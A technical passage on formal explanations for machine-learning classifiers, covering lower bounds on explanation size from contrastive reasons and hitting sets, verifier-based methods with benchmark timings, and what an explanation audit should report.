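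A strict sufficient reason must hold for every allowed input, so confirming one requires a proof, and no number of samples is enough. On two datasets, most of the explanations for neural additive models that passed sampling were not sufficient.

### A lower bound from testing every small set

An image with 50 regions has 50 single regions, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, or 20,875 sets in all. If neither the empty set nor any of these sets reaches the target, every explanation has at least four regions. This check takes about 16 times as many evaluations as a full greedy ordering, which takes 1,275. At 100 images per second, the check takes three and a half minutes. Checking the 230,300 sets of four would take another 38 minutes, and the 2.1 million sets of five nearly six hours.

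If the score is monotone, testing only the triples is enough, because any smaller explanation would still reach the target after we added features to make it a triple. Without monotonicity, failed tests rule out only the sets tested. Suppose a model outputs whether two features are equal. Each feature is independently 1 with probability 0.1, and both are 1 in the input. The empty set scores 0.82, because the features usually match, but keeping either feature at 1 lowers the score to 0.1. If the target is 0.8, neither feature alone reaches it, although the empty set does.

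Sampling makes the check require more computation. The auditor has to be confident about all 20,875 scores at once, which requires a margin of about 0.08 with 1,000 samples per set. For a target of 0.9, the auditor can then rule out a set only if its estimated score is below 0.82.

### A lower bound from contrastive reasons

For strict sufficient reasons, a few well-chosen inputs can replace thousands of tests. Every strict sufficient reason S shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason C. Otherwise, we could flip the prediction by changing the features in C while S kept its values, so S would not be sufficient. So if we find m contrastive reasons, no two of which share a feature, every strict sufficient reason must have at least m features, one from each.

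In the five-weight linear example, switching off x1 and x4 lowers the total from 16 to 8, below the threshold of 9. Switching off x2, x3 and x5 does the same. The sets {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x5} are contrastive reasons with no feature in common, so every sufficient reason has at least two features. Greedy search found {x1, x2}, so two is the minimum. This proof takes two runs of the model and is valid however we found the two sets.

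Counting non-overlapping contrastive reasons doesn't always give the best lower bound. In a majority vote of three features that are all 1, the smallest contrastive reasons are the three pairs. Any two pairs overlap, so this method proves only that at least one feature is necessary. But no single feature belongs to all three pairs, so the minimum is two. A better bound is the size of the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set containing at least one feature from every known contrastive reason. This bound is valid even if the list of contrastive reasons is incomplete. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa, so with a complete list the bound equals the minimum.

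*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) used this bound on small networks that recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing in 784-pixel images. One search deleted pixels to shrink the explanation while another looked for contrastive reasons, which are sets of pixels that can flip the prediction, of one or two pixels. Every explanation must include each pixel that can flip the prediction alone and at least one pixel from each contrastive pair. The lower bound is therefore the number of those single pixels plus the smallest number of pixels that covers every pair. After an hour, the explanation was on average 1.61 times as large as the lower bound for digits and 1.19 times for clothing.

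These ratios may be too favorable. Bassan and Katz handled the pairs with a fast algorithm that repeatedly takes a pair not yet hit and adds both of its pixels to the set. The resulting set can be up to twice the size of the smallest hitting set, so only half its size is a safe lower bound. They don't mention halving it in their description of the experiments.

The same argument works for any monotone score. If the features outside C together score below δ, then so does every subset of them, so any set that reaches δ must contain a member of C. The argument therefore covers the whole-model sufficiency score, which is monotone for any model and distribution.

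This check fails for a single prediction when δ is below 1. In the example of two equal features, dropping either one lowers the score to 0.1, which would suggest that both are necessary, but the empty set reaches the target. The error can be large. In the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, strict reasons need at least 251 features, while one is enough for δ = 0.99. The contrastive changes must also stay within the range that the explanation covers. If an explanation covers only small changes in brightness, turning a pixel from white to black proves nothing about it.

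### Exact methods

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives an algorithm that raises the lower bound until it meets the upper one:

1. Find a smallest hitting set of the contrastive reasons found so far. At the start there are none, so this is the empty set.
2. Ask a solver whether that set is sufficient. If it is, stop, because it is a minimum explanation.
3. Otherwise the solver returns an input that agrees with x on the set but gets a different prediction. The features on which this input differs from x form a new contrastive reason. Add it to the list and go back to step 1.

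For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (1, 1, 1), the empty set is not sufficient, and the solver might return (0, 0, 1), which gives the contrastive reason {x1, x2}. If the algorithm tries {x2} next, the solver returns (0, 1, 0), which gives {x1, x3}. Only x1 is in both reasons, and {x1} is sufficient, so the algorithm stops. If time runs out earlier, the size of the latest hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

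Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, though *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. The number of contrastive reasons can be a bigger obstacle. For tree ensembles, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) lists them all by going through every combination of one leaf per tree. Five trees with eight leaves each have 32,768 combinations, and fifty have about 10^45.

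A subset-minimal explanation is much easier to find. It takes only about one sufficiency check per feature, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Most recent programs therefore delete features one at a time and certify subset-minimality, even when their papers call the result "optimal".

For boosted trees, each check can be written as a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver satisfies a set of logical rules while maximizing a weighted sum. The rules describe the paths through the trees, and the weights are the leaf scores. The solver looks for the input that agrees with x on the kept features and most favors another class. If even that input gets the original prediction, the kept features are sufficient. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026) explained 3,755 predictions this way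 on 21 datasets, and no run reached the five-minute limit. They also explained small neural networks with a mixed-integer programming solver.

For larger networks, a verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and the others over all allowed changes. If the bound is positive, the pixel being tested can be left out of the explanation. If not, the verifier looks for a counterexample and splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU unit on and one with it off. The number of cases can double with every split, so programs set a time limit. VeriX and VeriX+ work roughly like this. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a faster successor, FaVeX, which reuses splits and counterexamples from earlier checks.

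The first two rows of the table give average results from Ignatiev and colleagues. The other rows give average results from De Palma and colleagues on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Allowed change per feature | Features in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 50 per class | any value | 9.0 | 1.5 seconds |
| Network with 24 ReLU units | any value | 19.7 | 0.2 seconds |
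| Network with 20 ReLU units | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Network with 100 ReLU units | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Network with 24,600 ReLU units | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Network with 230,000 ReLU units | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

In the last row, the verifier ran out of time on 249 of the 457 pixels, so those 249 may be unnecessary. The standard method keeps such pixels fixed during later checks. It took over seven hours to explain a CIFAR-10 photograph on the same architecture, and the verifier did not show that any of the explanation's 731 pixels was necessary. De Palma and colleagues point out that these networks, with up to 17 million parameters, are small compared with many used in real applications.

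Even when every check finishes, a subset-minimal explanation can be far larger than the minimum. Comparing published results can show this without a lower bound. On the smallest traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues found explanations averaging 737 pixels with VeriX's deletion order and 352 with their own. The minimum can't exceed the smaller result, so explanations from VeriX's order were, on average, more than twice as large as necessary.

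*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) deletes many pixels at once. It uses linear bounds on the network to bound how much deleting each pixel could reduce the margin, and deletes a group only if these worst-case reductions add up to less than the margin. Testing pixels separately and deleting all that pass could remove both copies of a redundant feature. Finding the largest group that meets FAME's condition is a knapsack problem with one limit per rival class. For two classes, deleting the pixels with the smallest worst-case reductions first is exact, as with the linear classifiers. With more classes, the greedy method kept an average of 6 to 9 more pixels than the optimum, out of 181 to 441, and was 9 to 13 times faster.

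This comparison covers a single round of deletion under the linear bounds, not the smallest explanation for the network itself. FAME's "distance to minimality" doesn't measure distance from that smallest explanation either, because it compares the result with a subset-minimal explanation. When Boumazouza and colleagues used VeriX+ to finish reducing FAME's explanations, the results for one digit classifier averaged 114 pixels, compared with 160 for VeriX+ alone. For one traffic-sign network, they were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

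Programs that delete features could also report a lower bound on explanation size with almost no extra computation. Whenever the verifier shows that a feature must stay, it finds a counterexample, and the features changed in that counterexample form a contrastive reason. The size of the smallest hitting set of these reasons is a lower bound, though it may be weak. If deletion ends at {x2, x3} in the three-feature example, the counterexamples give the reasons {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Both contain x1, so the bound is one. In this example, x1 alone is also an explanation, smaller than the one deletion found.

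### Cheaper tests

An auditor without a verifier or time for enumeration can still look for evidence that an explanation is too large. The simplest test is to run both greedy searches and compare the sizes of their results. If forward search returns nine features and backward search returns two, the forward result is at least 4.5 times as large as the minimum. Agreement between them doesn't prove that either result is near-minimal. In the earlier trigger example with a bonus for all nine decoys, both searches return nine features, although two suffice.

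Restarts with a random deletion order can find small explanations that greedy search always misses. In the example where c has nine backups, backward greedy search always deletes c first. Random deletion misses {c} only if c comes first among the ten features, so three restarts all miss it only one time in a thousand. Masking the explanation and searching the remaining features for another, as Carter and colleagues do, can also reveal a smaller one if the two don't overlap. Restarts can lower the upper bound on the minimum size but can't raise the lower bound.

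Pair screening computes the interaction of every pair of features to find those that work only together. With no other features present, this takes 1,276 scores for 50 features and finds the two-part trigger among decoys. It misses a three-part trigger because any two of the parts add nothing. Removing each feature and each pair from the full set takes another 1,276 scores and finds a trigger with any number of parts, because removing one part causes the entire loss and removing a second adds none. But if a backup takes over when the trigger breaks, these scores show no interaction, so a three-part trigger with a backup is missed by both screenings.

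Sampling the submodularity ratio γ has a similar limit. A single pair of sets can refute a claimed lower bound on γ, just as a single rising gain in the greedy curve refutes submodularity, but sampling pairs cannot prove the bound. Suppose 48 features add 0.1 each, and two more add 1 together but nothing alone, so that γ is 0. If we test 200 random groups of ten features against the empty set, about seven will contain both of those two features. In those groups the separate gains sum to 0.8 and the joint gain is 1.8, a ratio of 0.44. The sample would suggest that greedy search is guaranteed 36 percent of the best score, but it has no guarantee because γ is 0.

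The lower bound from Wolsey's theorem needs a score that is monotone and submodular, which sampling can't establish either.

### What an audit should report

An explanation's size means little without the rule for filling in missing features, because the same six features may be sufficient with a gray baseline but not with random values. The table shows a statement for a hypothetical image with 50 regions.

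| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Objective | The classifier gives the label "dog" a probability of at least 0.9. |
| Removal method | Gray replaces every region outside the explanation. |
| Size found | Forward greedy search found six regions that reach 0.92. |
| Lower bound | Four, because no set of up to three regions reaches 0.9. The explanation is at most 1.5 times as large as the minimum. |
| Evaluations | 285 for the search and 20,876 for the lower bound, including the empty set. |

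Each score is exact when the baseline is fixed. If the scores come from sampling, the statement should also give the number of fresh samples and the confidence limits for both bounds. If the auditor has tested only the empty set and it fails, the lower bound is one, so the six regions could be six times the minimum number.
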